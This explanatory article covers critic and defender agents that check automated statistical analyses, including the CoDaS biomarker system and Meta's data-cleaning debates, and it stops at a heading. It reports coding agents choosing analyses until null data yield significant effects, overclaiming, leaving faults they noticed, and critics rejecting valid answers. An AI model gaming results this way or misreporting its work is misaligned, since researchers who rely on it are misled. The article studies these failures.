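# Critic and defender agents for catching confounders and artifacts in automated statistical analysis

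## How automated analysis produces false findings, and what a critic and a defender are meant to do

Critic and defender agents are AI programs that argue over a statistical result before anyone accepts it. An automated analysis searches a dataset and proposes an association worth reporting, for instance that people who use their phones at night are more often depressed. The association is called a candidate finding until someone accepts or rejects it. The critic is instructed to find reasons the finding is wrong, and the defender is instructed to argue from the evidence for keeping it. A judge, which may be another agent, a fixed rule or a person, then decides. Researchers build these systems because AI agents now produce candidate findings faster than people can check them, and many are false. It is an open question whether the argument catches errors that ordinary statistical checks would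 miss.

The programs that do the searching are mostly coding agents, which are large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that can open files and run code on a computer. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used one. The researcher puts some data files in a folder and types a request, which may specify an exact test or may amount to "find me something interesting". The agent reads the descriptions of the variables, picks an outcome and a variable that might be associated with it, writes a short program to test the association, runs it and reads the output. It then revises the analysis, perhaps by dropping some participants, adjusting for age or trying another outcome, and repeats the process until it settles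 on a result to write up.

The same loop works well for writing software, but Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that this is a misleading guide to how it works for data analysis. Faulty programs crash or fail their tests, so each round eliminates some wrong answers, whereas a faulty analysis runs as smoothly as a sound one. Without a new experiment, nothing in the loop rules out a wrong hypothesis, and extra rounds mostly produce more explanations that fit the same data.

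### Associations that mislead

A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even though neither affects the other. Suppose a survey covers 1,000 people, half of whom work shifts. Among shift workers, 80% use their phones at night and 40% are depressed. Among everyone else, the figures are 20% and 10%. Within each group, phone use is unrelated to depression.

| | Night-time users | Of whom depressed | Non-users | Of whom depressed |
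|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift workers (500) | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Others (500) | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Everyone (1,000) | 500 | 170 (34%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

An agent that looks only at the bottom row finds that 34% of night-time users are depressed, compared with 16% of non-users. But four in five users work shifts, compared with one in five non-users, so the agent is mostly comparing shift workers with other people. Users and non-users have the same rate of depression among shift workers, and also among people who don't work shifts.

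A significance test does not detect this. Its p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if phone use and depression were unrelated, and here it is below one in a billion. A larger sample would make it even smaller, and a second survey of the same population would show the same gap. The remedy is to compare people who work similar hours, which is easy if the survey recorded working hours. If it did not, the agent can suspect a confounder but cannot test for this one.

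Several other faults produce associations that look just as solid. An artifact is a pattern that comes from how people collected, coded or processed the data, not from what they were studying. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) documents one in a gene-expression dataset on Parkinson's disease, where the gene readings predicted which enrollment wave a patient belonged to. Target leakage occurs when information about the outcome slips into the variables meant to predict it, as when a model "predicts" depression from a list of prescriptions that includes antidepressants. Construct overlap means the predictor measures much the same thing as the outcome, so their association is nearly true by definition. For example, a fatigue questionnaire will track a depression score partly because depression questionnaires also ask about tiredness.

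Analytic flexibility is the range of defensible choices in an analysis that can lead to different conclusions. Fa and Culjak gave two agents data from the same US health survey and told one to find a link between vitamin D and depression and the other to find none. Both succeeded with defensible analyses, which gave p-values of 0.0006 and 0.855 respectively.

### Chance, and the size of the search

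Some candidate findings are due to chance. By convention, a result counts as significant when its p-value is below 0.05, which happens in about one test out of twenty when there is no real effect. An agent that tests 200 variables unrelated to depression will therefore get, on average, about ten false positives.

The usual remedy is a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. The analyst chooses *q*, the share of false findings to tolerate, say 5%, and sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest. The analyst then finds the largest rank *k* whose p-value is no greater than (*k*/*m*) × *q* and reports the findings ranked 1 to *k*. With 200 tests, a lone finding needs a p-value of 0.00025 or less, but if twenty p-values are at or below 0.005, the analyst reports all twenty. For independent tests, the false share among reported findings averages no more than 5%.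 The procedure guards only against chance findings, so the phone-use association would pass it easily.

It also needs a true value of *m*, which is hard to determine with an agent. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Kucharski asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to look for interesting patterns in a dataset of simulated noise. At the end of the first session, Claude acknowledged that, with 100 people and about 25 exploratory tests, nothing survived correction. In a fresh session with the same data, it reported that women took part in twice as many leisure activities as men, with a p-value of 0.0001. That result would have survived correction for 25 tests, since the cut-off for a single finding among 25 is 0.002.

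Gunsilius and colleagues measured the problem on a larger scale by simulating 100 trials of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants, random assignment and nine outcomes at both 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, the sample and the adjustments. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97 of the 99 trials in which its code ran, whereas a test fixed in advance would have produced about five. In similar simulations, GPT-6.1-Sol reported a significant effect 88% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time. Random assignment rules out confounding here. The agents' test programs were also sound in themselves, since programs from a companion experiment gave false positives 4 to 6% of the time when run on fresh data with no effect. The false findings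 came from how the agents chose which test to report. Some agents corrected for multiple testing, but these corrections were insufficient because the agents had already looked at the data when they decided which tests to count.

Their own correction exploits the fact that an agent, unlike a human analyst, can start again with no memory of what it saw. They draw random subsamples of the data and run the agent's final program on each, which shows where the result looks at least as good as the reported one and where it looks worse. Then they restart the agent on subsamples of both kinds and count how often it picks the same analysis again. The corrected p-value is the reported one multiplied by λ, where

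λ = (probability that the agent picks this analysis when its p-value is at least this small) ÷ (probability that the agent picks it at all).

If the results don't influence the choice of analysis, λ is 1. Luna picked its original analysis again on 10.1% of the favourable subsamples and on 0.3% of the others. The median λ was 19, which raises a reported p-value of 0.01 to 0.19.

The correction reduced false positives from 98% to 5.1%, but it also missed more real effects. When the programme truly raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, while the corrected test, in a version with fewer restarts, detected it about half the time. This is a high standard for any critic to meet, since the procedure involves no argument. But the procedure corrects only for selection. If the agent would have reported a confounded association whatever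 its p-value, λ is 1 and the correction leaves the result unchanged.

### How common the errors are

Leakage was widespread before agents did any analysis. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites a catalogue by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Leakage persists partly because it makes results look better. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment that deliberately introduced five kinds of leak across eight datasets and three types of model, and measured the change in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The largest increase, averaging 2.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 4.9), came from replacing each category with the average outcome of its members, including those in the test rows. Choosing predictors using data that included the test rows added 1.9 points, and letting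 duplicate rows into the test set added 1.5.

Those amounts are small enough that a reader would hardly notice them. They can be far larger in medical data, where there are many variables and few patients. In the Parkinson's audit, choosing gene measurements by their association with the diagnosis across all patients, including those in the test set, raised a model's apparent accuracy from 0.71 to nearly perfect. Because leaks like this raise scores, an agent that tries many versions of an analysis and keeps the best-scoring one will tend to keep a version with a leak.

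*LeakBench* (2026) examines that incentive in agents that build clinical prediction models. Its audit is a library of executable checks, including one that tests whether each variable would have been available at the moment of prediction. Such checks are deterministic, meaning that fixed code runs them and no language model can alter the result. The audit keeps its six verdicts separate, on the grounds that a single validity score would give agents another number to optimize.

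Counts of agents' errors in general are all high. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) covers 800 research runs by eight models on 100 tasks. It established overclaiming in 78.1% of the runs and circular validation in 69.0%. The most frequent pattern, at 82.5%, is labeled "Uncorrected-SelfAware", which suggests that the agent noticed faults and left them in place. If so, a critic that only points out problems would often repeat what the agent already knew.

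*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) is a smaller study, but its ground truth is firmer because blinded human experts read the final reports. At the 40 points where the evidence was invalid and the agent should have stopped, the reports relied on it anyway 47% of the time (interval 31% to 61%). Where carrying on was correct, the reports claimed too much in 30% of cases. Neither study gives the share of reported associations that are false, and their definitions of failure differ too much to combine their figures. Both found faults in the finished write-up, where a last review could still catch them.

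### Critic, defender and judge

Scientists have always known that they should try to refute their own results, but they have often skipped this because serious attempts take time. Fa and Culjak argue that an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can attempt a refutation just as easily. They would therefore have the agent propose other explanations for each claim and run the checks most likely to refute it. For the phone-use finding, a competent critic would ask what else distinguishes people who are awake at night, find the column for working hours and split the sample by it.

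A critic's usefulness depends largely on whether it can analyze the data itself. *AdaPRA* (2026), which concerns the supervision of data-science agents, lists leaked validation sets and unsound validation among their errors, and notes that some errors leave no trace in the record of the agent's steps. A critic that reads only the write-up will miss those. It can also object to any finding, since "there may be an unmeasured confounder" applies to every observational study. A grounded critic must run code on the data and cite the result before it objects, so it cannot object on that basis alone.

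The defender is meant to prevent the opposite error, which is rejecting a true finding. A language model told to find fault will generally raise objections, whether or not the finding is true. Suppose 40 of 100 candidate findings are real, and the critic persuades the judge to reject all 100. The critic has caught all 60 false findings, so it would look perfect if only those were counted, but the 40 real ones have been lost too. The defender is meant to answer the objections that are wrong, for example by showing that the association holds within each group or that the variable suspected of leaking the outcome was recorded before it. CoDaS, a system that searches for candidate biomarkers, uses both a critic and a defender.

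Assigning people to argue opposite sides is an old practice. The Catholic Church long had a devil's advocate argue against each proposed saint and another official argue in favour, and committees have borrowed the role to keep members from agreeing too easily. In AI, the idea goes back to *AI safety via debate*, a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. They asked how a person could supervise a system that understands a question better than the person does. In their scheme, two AIs defend different answers in short alternating statements, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, because the honest side can keep challenging the weak step until the dispute narrows to one claim small enough for the judge to check.

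Data analysis fits this scheme only in part. Irving and colleagues meant to train their debaters to win, whereas a critic or defender may be an ordinary model instructed to play that role. Some disputes also never come down to a claim the judge can check. The judge can check whether the gap disappears among shift workers if the survey recorded shifts. If it did not, the judge has to choose between two plausible explanations and may side with whichever agent argues better. Experiments on AI judges have tested this risk.

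*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies of arguing agents, and its definitions help distinguish a lone critic from a critic paired with a defender. A lone critic sends objections to the analyst or the judge, which does not meet the survey's definition of debate because nobody replies. Adding a defender makes it a debate with assigned sides. One system in the survey, for example, uses a prosecution and a defence to decide whether a news story is fake. Assigning sides guarantees that someone makes the counterargument, but Motger and colleagues warn that it can also impose conflict where the task does not call for it. The defender then has to support even a worthless finding, and the critic has to object to even a solid one.

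In a panel of reviewers, each member assesses the finding without being assigned a side, often from a different specialism, and a vote or a chair combines the opinions. This avoids forced disagreement, but the panel's value depends on its members making different mistakes. In 81.5% of the 151 designs that Motger and colleagues coded, all the agents in a debate ran on the same underlying model. Five reviewers that share a model may well overlook the same confounder, and their unanimous vote would then be little better evidence than one reviewer's opinion.

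## CoDaS: how a Critic and a Defender decide on a candidate biomarker

CoDaS (AI Co-Data-Scientist) is a system of AI agents that searches data from fitness trackers and smartphones for biomarkers, measurable signs of a person's health. In *CoDaS*, Kim, Rahman and colleagues (2026) applied it to depression and to insulin resistance, a condition that often precedes diabetes. The team is from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the agents run on Google's Gemini models. Kim's (2026) post on Google's research blog, *An AI tool for prioritizing candidate biomarkers from wearable sensor data*, calls the same system the Biomarker Discovery Framework.

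The researchers ran CoDaS separately on three groups of people, or cohorts.

| Cohort | Participants | Data | Outcome | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWB (Digital Wellbeing) | 7,497 US adults | About four weeks from phones and Fitbits | PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire scored 0 to 24 | 197 |
| GLOBEM | 497 US undergraduates (704 observations) | About 11 weeks from phones and Fitbits | PHQ-4, a four-question screening score from 0 to 12 | 5,508 |
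| WEAR-ME | 1,078 US adults | At least two weeks from a tracker, plus a fasting blood test | HOMA-IR, a measure of insulin resistance | 71 |

GLOBEM has more observations than people because some students took part in more than one year. It is also by far the weakest dataset, with over half of its values missing.

DWB is the largest, and most of the depression findings come from it. *Research Protocol for the Google Health Digital Well-being Study* (McDuff, Barakat and colleagues, 2023) describes plans to log which categories of app people used and when, where they went and how they moved, along with heart rate and sleep for Fitbit owners. The protocol already included the hypothesis that using a phone before bed harms mental health by disturbing sleep. Daniel McDuff was later a senior author on the CoDaS paper.

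### From a request to a draft report

Kim illustrates the process with a request to find signs of depression severity in the DWB data. In the first phase, an agent called the Scout checks what the dataset contains, how much is missing and which column holds the outcome. The researchers had fixed the outcome for DWB in advance, but the Scout chose the PHQ-4 for GLOBEM because far more of the data had a PHQ-4 score than a score on the alternative.

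In the second phase, other agents search the medical literature and propose variables that might track the outcome. For depression, they proposed measures of irregular sleep, including how much the length of a person's main sleep varies from night to night.

The third phase repeats in rounds. In each round, fixed code computes each proposed variable, measures its correlation with the outcome and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to all of that round's tests. Agents interpret the results, the Critic points out gaps, and a module called the GapChecker judges whether another round is worthwhile. Sleep variability ranked highest, with a correlation of 0.252.

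That figure is a Spearman correlation, written ρ. The code ranks participants by sleep variability, ranks them again by depression score, and measures how closely the two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). A value of 0.252 is weak, since one ranking accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

CoDaS corrects for multiple tests within each round, but its agents decide what to try next after seeing earlier results. Gunsilius and colleagues found that such corrections can be far from adequate. In DWB, the leading correlations are too strong for chance to be the main concern, but in GLOBEM chance is a serious concern.

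The fourth phase consists of 11 statistical checks and the debate between the Critic and the Defender. In the fifth, agents look for a biological explanation and for earlier reports of the same link. They attributed the sleep result to an unstable body clock and classed the link as well established. In the sixth, writing agents draft a report for a human expert. To keep the language model from inventing a sample size or a p-value, they copy the report's numbers from a sheet that fixed code has filled in.

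Sleep variability passed all 11 checks. But the PHQ-8 includes a question about sleep, so its association with depression may partly reflect construct overlap, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The checks use the total depression score, so none can separate the sleep question from the rest.

### Keeping the outcome out of the predictors

CoDaS builds new variables by combining old ones, which makes target leakage easy. WEAR-ME is the clearest case because its outcome is itself a formula, given in *Insulin Resistance Prediction From Wearables and Routine Blood Biomarkers* (2025):

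HOMA-IR = fasting insulin (µU/ml) × fasting glucose (mg/dL) ÷ 405

Someone with an insulin level of 10 and a glucose level of 100 has a HOMA-IR of about 2.5. Any variable computed from glucose will "predict" HOMA-IR, because HOMA-IR is itself computed from glucose and insulin.

As a first safeguard, CoDaS removes the outcome and its close proxies when it loads the data, before any agent builds a variable. For HOMA-IR it removes fasting glucose, and for the PHQ-4 it removes the BDI-II, another depression questionnaire.

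The second is label isolation. Only fixed code handles participants' outcome values, and it runs separately from the language models. The agents receive summaries, such as the direction of a correlation and the range its p-value falls in. An agent therefore cannot build a variable out of the outcome scores, though it can still favour whichever variable correlates best with the outcome, because it receives these results.

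The third safeguard removes candidates that are transformed copies of excluded variables. It drops any candidate whose Spearman correlation with an excluded variable exceeds 0.85 in absolute value. Spearman correlation depends only on rank order, which doesn't change when positive values are squared or logged, so a squared copy of a positive variable has a correlation of exactly 1 with the original. Kim and colleagues report that no candidate fell between 0.80 and 0.90, so a slightly different cut-off would have removed the same candidates.

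The threshold is less effective at catching mixtures. Suppose an agent multiplied glucose by triglycerides, a type of blood fat. Triglyceride levels vary far more from person to person than fasting glucose does, so the product would rank people mostly by triglycerides and could correlate with glucose at well below 0.85. A critic that reads how the variable was built would see glucose in the formula, and so could catch a problem that the numerical rule misses.

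### The 11 checks

All 11 checks are deterministic.

| | Check | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replication | Recomputes the correlation in a held-out group of at least 20 participants |
| 2 | Permutation | Compares the correlation with 1,000 others obtained by shuffling the outcome |
| 3 | Bootstrap | Recomputes the correlation on 1,000 resamples and fails the candidate if the 95% interval includes zero |
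| 4 | Leave-one-out | Drops each participant in turn and fails the candidate if the correlation ever changes sign |
| 5 | Subgroup consistency | Repeats the analysis within parts of the cohort, such as men and women |
| 6 | Method triangulation | Repeats the test with two other measures of correlation, Pearson's and Kendall's |
| 7 | Construct validity | Rejects a correlation too strong to be believable, normally one above 0.85 |
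| 8 | Causal robustness | Adjusts for demographics and for biomarkers that have already passed |
| 9 | Construct independence | Looks for variables built from ingredients that closely track the outcome |
| 10 | Interval consistency | Confirms that the correlation has the same sign as the midpoint of its bootstrap interval |
| 11 | Discriminative power | Requires an AUC of at least 0.55 for telling high scorers from low scorers |

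A permutation test estimates what correlations chance alone would produce. The code shuffles the depression scores among participants and computes the correlation again. This breaks any real link, so any remaining correlation is due to chance. The code does this 1,000 times and counts how often a shuffled correlation is at least as strong as the original. With 7,497 people, about 95% of shuffled correlations will lie between −0.023 and 0.023, so a correlation of 0.252 is far outside the range expected by chance.

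A bootstrap estimates how much a result might change with a different sample of people. The code draws 7,497 participants at random from the cohort of 7,497, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. It computes the correlation in this sample, then repeats both steps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which for sleep variability runs from 0.23 to 0.27.

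Check 8 uses partial correlation, which measures how closely two variables are associated once a third has been taken into account. The code predicts each of the two from the third, subtracts the predictions and correlates what is left. For a single control variable *z*, this amounts to

r(xy, given z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) ÷ √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

In the invented survey of 1,000 people, shift work explained the link between night-time phone use and depression. Phone use correlates 0.208 with depression and 0.6 with shift work, and shift work correlates 0.346 with depression. Since 0.6 × 0.346 is also 0.208, the numerator of the partial correlation is zero, so no association remains after controlling for shift work.

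The adjustment for earlier biomarkers is harder to interpret. If phone use disturbs sleep and poor sleep causes depression, as McDuff's team suspected, then adjusting for sleep removes part of a real effect. If poor sleep instead causes both phone use and depression, the same adjustment removes confounding. The calculation is identical in both cases, so the code cannot distinguish them.

A score of 10 out of 11 is less impressive than it sounds, because several checks are almost impossible to fail in a cohort as large as DWB. Dropping one person out of 7,497 moves a rank correlation by less than 0.001, so check 4 will pass any candidate whose correlation is not close to zero. Check 10 nearly always passes when check 3 does. Even a correlation of 0.06 would normally pass checks 2, 3, 4 and 10, whatever produced it. Kim and colleagues also warn that the checks overlap and should not be read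 as 11 separate significance tests.

### From checks to labels

To earn the top label, a candidate must pass at least 70% of the checks that apply to it, or at least eight if all 11 apply. It must also pass four core checks: replication, permutation, bootstrap and interval consistency. CoDaS gives the label "conditional" to candidates that pass 40 to 70% of their checks and to some that it downgrades for a marginal effect size. It rejects the rest, and it immediately rejects any candidate that fails all three of replication, permutation and bootstrap.

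Construct validity, construct independence and interval consistency are hard gates, meaning that CoDaS rejects a candidate that fails any of them, regardless of the total. Construct independence is less strict than "hard gate" implies, since the rules allow CoDaS either to reject an overlapping candidate or to flag the overlap in the report.

Kim and colleagues originally called the top label "validated" but now call it "screened". They stress that it means only that a candidate survived these internal checks. Kim's blog post lists five labels: screened, conditional, exploratory, rejected and unstable.

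Check 8, the main test for confounding, is neither a core check nor a hard gate. An association that disappears after adjustment for demographics, reverses among men and barely separates high scorers from low ones would fail checks 5, 8 and 11. If it passed the other eight, it would still qualify for the top label under the published rules.

The labels also depend on judgments that the thresholds do not cover. In DWB, the ratio of night-time to daytime social media use passed all 11 checks with a correlation of 0.222 but was labelled conditional. A measure of how similar each hour's step count is to the next hour's also passed all 11, with a correlation of only 0.072, and received the top label. Kim and colleagues attribute such downgrades to borderline effect sizes or marginal consistency between subgroups, but give no cut-off for either.

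The GLOBEM results raise more serious doubts. One candidate, the timing of incoming phone calls, had a correlation with the PHQ-4 of −0.145 in the discovery data and +0.435 in the held-out data. An earlier version of the paper gave it the top label, with 8 of 11 checks passed. That label requires a candidate to pass replication, so either the code ignored the change of sign or the label did not follow the rules. The current version calls the candidate unstable. Three other candidates passed only 4 of 11 checks (36%), which would mean rejection if all 11 applied, but they remain listed as exploratory. One of them is variability in when students fall asleep, which Kim and colleagues cite as suggestive support for the sleep result in DWB.

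These decisions affect the paper's headline figures of 41 candidate biomarkers for mental health and 25 for metabolic health. The 41 equals the 34 candidates listed for DWB plus all seven for GLOBEM, so it appears to include the unstable GLOBEM candidate.

### What the Critic, the Defender and the Orchestrator do

The Critic challenges each candidate by looking for statistical artifacts, leakage, confounding, biological implausibility and conflicts with published research. The Defender uses the empirical evidence to argue for keeping it. Both can use a memory, a set of tools and a sheet of computed results that all the agents share, but like the other language-model agents, they see only summaries of the outcome data.

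The Orchestrator starts the debate, moves candidates from one phase to the next and decides when to search further. It can also consult a human expert, for instance when a candidate predicts the outcome very well but nothing similar appears in the literature, or when a strong result contradicts accepted findings. The expert comments on plausibility and mechanism without seeing the raw data or the models' performance figures.

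Kim and colleagues do not give the prompts for the Critic and the Defender, the number of rounds they argue or the rule that settles a dispute. The Orchestrator might weigh the two arguments, or the check results might determine the verdict regardless of them. The paper offers some support for each reading, since it describes the verdicts as the output of fixed code but credits the Critic with particular rejections. It also leaves open whether a good defense can rescue a candidate that has failed a hard gate. Other researchers can request the code, subject to company restrictions.

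The Critic is at least partly a grounded critic, because its analysis includes correlations with excluded variables. The paper does not say the Critic must run a test before raising other objections, such as confounding. Both agents run on Gemini models, so they may overlook the same problems.

### Squared glucose

The paper's main example of a rejection by the Critic is the square of a participant's glucose level, a candidate predictor of HOMA-IR. It had passed 10 of the 11 checks, but the Critic rejected it because it was not independent of the outcome. The paper does not report what, if anything, the Defender argued.

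The Critic was right, and the case shows why passing many checks would be a poor defense of a candidate. A leaked variable will do well on most of the checks because it contains part of the outcome. It will replicate in new participants, pass shuffling and resampling tests, and hold up in both men and women.

The written rules would probably have rejected squared glucose without a debate, for three reasons, although Kim and colleagues did not test this directly. First, CoDaS removes fasting glucose at loading, so no agent should have been able to square it. The paper doesn't explain how the variable got through. Second, its rank correlation with glucose would have been exactly 1, far above the 0.85 limit. Third, the one check it failed was probably a hard gate, because the stated reason for rejecting it was a lack of construct independence, which is the subject of check 9.

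This is an inference, and its weak point is that the paper describes the 0.85 comparison as part of the Critic's analysis, so removing the Critic might also remove the comparison. But computing a rank correlation and comparing it with a threshold takes a few lines of code and no debate between agents. If that calculation is what caught squared glucose, the Critic caught it with a deterministic check that could run without an agent.

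### The triglyceride/HDL ratio

CoDaS also rejected the ratio of triglycerides to HDL ("good") cholesterol. Its correlation with HOMA-IR was 0.542, the strongest of any candidate listed for WEAR-ME, and it too had passed 10 of 11 checks. Unlike glucose, neither triglycerides nor HDL appears in the formula for HOMA-IR.

In an earlier version of the paper, Kim and colleagues attributed this rejection to the Critic's independence test and called the correlation nearly tautological, although it was far below the 0.85 limit. In the current version, they acknowledge that the ratio is not a component of HOMA-IR and say instead that it adds little because doctors already measure both lipids and use them to judge metabolic risk. They now present the ratio as a control that shows the difference between a valid association and a useful one.

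That distinction is reasonable, but CoDaS applied it inconsistently. The ratio of total cholesterol to HDL also comes from a routine lipid test, yet it received the top label with a correlation of 0.344. The case also shows why a judge needs a clear question. Rejecting the triglyceride ratio makes sense if the question is whether doctors would learn anything new from it, but if the question is whether the association is real, the rejection was the kind of mistake a defender is meant to prevent.

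### Steps divided by resting heart rate

CoDaS built this ratio after its agents found research linking physical fitness to how the body handles glucose. People who walk more and have lower resting heart rates score higher on it, and people with higher scores tend to have less insulin resistance (ρ = −0.374). The ratio passed all 11 checks and kept the top label. Its correlation with insulin resistance is only slightly stronger than that of average steps alone (−0.318) or median resting heart rate alone (0.347).

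The ratio shares no inputs with HOMA-IR, so the objections that ruled out squared glucose do not apply. But Kim and colleagues note that arthritis or a disability can lower a person's step count, and that beta-blockers and other heart drugs can change the resting heart rate. Someone with painful knees may therefore look unfit, and someone on medication may look fitter than they are. The researchers recommend testing the ratio in people whose mobility and medication are known before doctors use it.

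### Night-time app use and the confounders nobody measured

People who used social apps more at night had higher depression scores (ρ = 0.246), and this candidate also passed all 11 checks. A confounder might still explain the link. The paper does not report whether the Critic raised this objection, but Kim and colleagues caution that CoDaS could adjust only for confounders the studies had measured.

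That limits what check 8 can rule out. The paper lists eight demographic variables for DWB (age, gender, education, marital status, disability, Hispanic ethnicity, financial status and living arrangement), but not working hours. In the invented survey, shift work alone produced a correlation of 0.208 between phone use and depression, not far below the one CoDaS found. If age and education were unrelated to shift work in that survey, adjusting for them would not change the correlation.

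Adjusting for a variable that is only weakly related to the confounder removes little of the confounding. Suppose the survey included income instead of working hours, and that income correlated 0.3 with shift work and was linked to phone use and depression only through shift work. Adjusting for income would reduce the correlation from 0.208 to 0.193. A candidate can therefore pass every check, including the one for confounding, even if its correlation with depression is entirely due to a common cause.

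The researchers' caveat is probably the right response to an objection that nobody can test, since rejecting the candidate would set a standard that no observational study could meet. But the caveat doesn't affect the label, so night-time app use is labelled "screened", just like a candidate with no obvious rival explanation.

A critic that could build its own variables might do more. The protocol by McDuff and colleagues included using phone location to estimate how much of the day each person spent at home, at work or elsewhere. If the hourly records are detailed enough, an agent could identify people who were at work in the middle of the night and repeat the analysis without them. This would make one vague objection testable, but it would not address medication or a natural tendency to stay up late, both of which Kim and colleagues name among the confounders they cannot rule out.

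## Meta's data-cleaning experiments: when a critic helps and when it does harm

To measure how often a critic is right, researchers need more than a single case such as squared glucose. They need to run many tasks with known answers, each with and without the critic. Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, did this at Meta for data cleaning, which means finding and fixing faulty entries in a table before analysis. Their experiments cover four model families and more than 6,000 task and set-up pairings.

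In the baseline, one agent reads a table and produces an answer. In the debate, a Generator produces the answer, and a Critic told to find errors checks each part of it against the table. The Critic accepts the answer, rejects it or asks for a revision, and gives its evidence. The Generator then revises, and the exchange can run for up to three rounds. No agent is assigned to judge the debate or defend the answer, so the Generator decides which objections to accept. Both agents apparently run on the same model.

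The tasks come from three benchmarks. In MaTElDa, the agent must list the faulty cells in tables of US government data. The faults, such as typos and missing values, were added on purpose, so the answers are known. In AutoDCWorkflow, the agent writes a cleaning workflow, a sequence of steps such as splitting a column of names and then removing duplicate rows. MMTU has shorter questions, and the researchers drew 200 of them, divided equally among spotting errors, filling in missing values, deciding whether two records describe the same thing, and matching the columns of two tables.

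For error detection, precision is the share of flagged cells that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty cells that the agent flags. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are. For workflows, the main score is factual consistency, the share of steps that refer to a column in the table. This is a weak test, since a step that ruins an existing column still counts as consistent.

### Better at finding errors, no better at planning repairs

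| Model | Error detection, F1: alone | With Critic | Workflows, factual consistency: alone | With Critic | Tokens per workflow: alone | With Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.191 | 0.465 | 0.871 | 0.855 | 3,281 | 14,056 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.078 | 0.388 | 0.796 | 0.667 | 4,043 | 18,139 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.150 | 0.226 | 0.912 | 0.785 | 5,137 | 26,245 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.145 | 0.219 | 0.800 | 0.645 | 7,997 | 58,637 |

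All four models detected errors better with the Critic, by statistically significant margins. Claude's precision rose from 0.279 to 0.685 and its recall from 0.172 to 0.441. It did better on 80 of the 100 tables and worse on 11. Parmar and colleagues attribute the gains to the Critic removing false alarms. That would explain the higher precision but not the higher recall, because removing flags cannot uncover more faulty cells. The standard Critic prompt also asks for problems that the Generator missed, so the exchange probably turned up new errors too.

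Gemini's gain came almost entirely from formatting. Working alone, Gemini scored zero on 87 of the 100 tables because the scoring program could not read its output. Stricter formatting instructions raised its solo score from 0.078 to 0.374, only 0.014 below the debate's score. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes the same problem in research on models that correct their own answers, where a change in how many answers the scorer can read looks like a change in reasoning.

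Claude's gain holds up better, though its size varies. Asking Claude the same question five times and taking a majority vote gave an F1 of 0.176, slightly below a single attempt, so extra attempts alone do not explain the improvement, though the vote used fewer than half as many tokens as the debate. On another selection of tables, Claude alone scored 0.301, and the gain ranged from 12 to 27 points depending on the wording of the Critic's instructions. These tables had at most 100 rows. On 15 tables with 10,000 rows, the gain shrank to 10 points, and Qwen3 and DeepSeek scored close to zero with or without a Critic.

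On workflows, factual consistency fell in all four comparisons, by 1.6 to 15.5 points. None of these drops is significant after the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive across a set of tests. But consistency also fell by 7.0 points in a later run with Claude on 84 tasks, and that drop was significant.

It is less clear whether the Critic damaged the tables. For Claude, the researchers also ran each workflow and found that the share of cells matching the correct table was 0.894 without the Critic and 0.899 with it. The program that runs the workflows skips steps it cannot carry out, so a step aimed at a column that doesn't exist does no harm. The Critic made Claude's results more erratic, raising the number of perfect workflows from 22 to 28 out of 50 and the number of complete failures from zero to two.

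The Critic greatly increased token use in every case. Tokens per workflow rose by a factor of 4.3 with Claude and 7.3 with DeepSeek. For error detection with Claude, the factor was 6.3.

### Critique-induced confusion

Parmar and colleagues call the failure on workflows "critique-induced confusion", in which the Critic raises a problem that does not exist and the Generator accepts it. Suppose a table of restaurants lists phone numbers in several formats, and the Generator proposes to standardize them. The Critic objects that this would delete the extensions some numbers have. No number in the table has an extension, but the Generator withdraws the correct step without checking, and the numbers stay inconsistent.

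In the transcripts, Claude, as Generator, agreed with 95.3% of the Critic's points. The most aggressive Critic raised 23.5 points per task, and only 48.1% of the steps that the debate added dealt with a real problem in the data. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports similar behaviour in debates between models of different ability, where models often gave up correct answers in response to their peers' reasoning.

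The loss of good answers is easiest to count in the task of filling in missing values, where the debate turned seven right answers into wrong ones and only one wrong answer into a right one over 50 questions. In a separate test, the researchers gave the Critic a checklist that included whether a proposed value already appears in the table. That check makes sense for a suspicious entry but is a poor way to judge a proposed replacement for a missing value, and this Critic wrongly rejected 66.3% of the valid answers.

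On workflows, unlike in the phone-number example, the confused Generator added needless steps more than it dropped good ones. Under the aggressive Critic, Claude's plans grew from 10.3 steps to 13.3. The share of targeted columns that needed cleaning fell from 0.461 to 0.353, while the plans still covered about as many of the columns that did need it.

Rewording the Critic's instructions did not reliably help. All six versions made Claude worse at filling in missing values, by 1.5 to 10.5 points. On workflows, four versions lowered the score and two raised it by about one point.

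### When rescues outnumber losses

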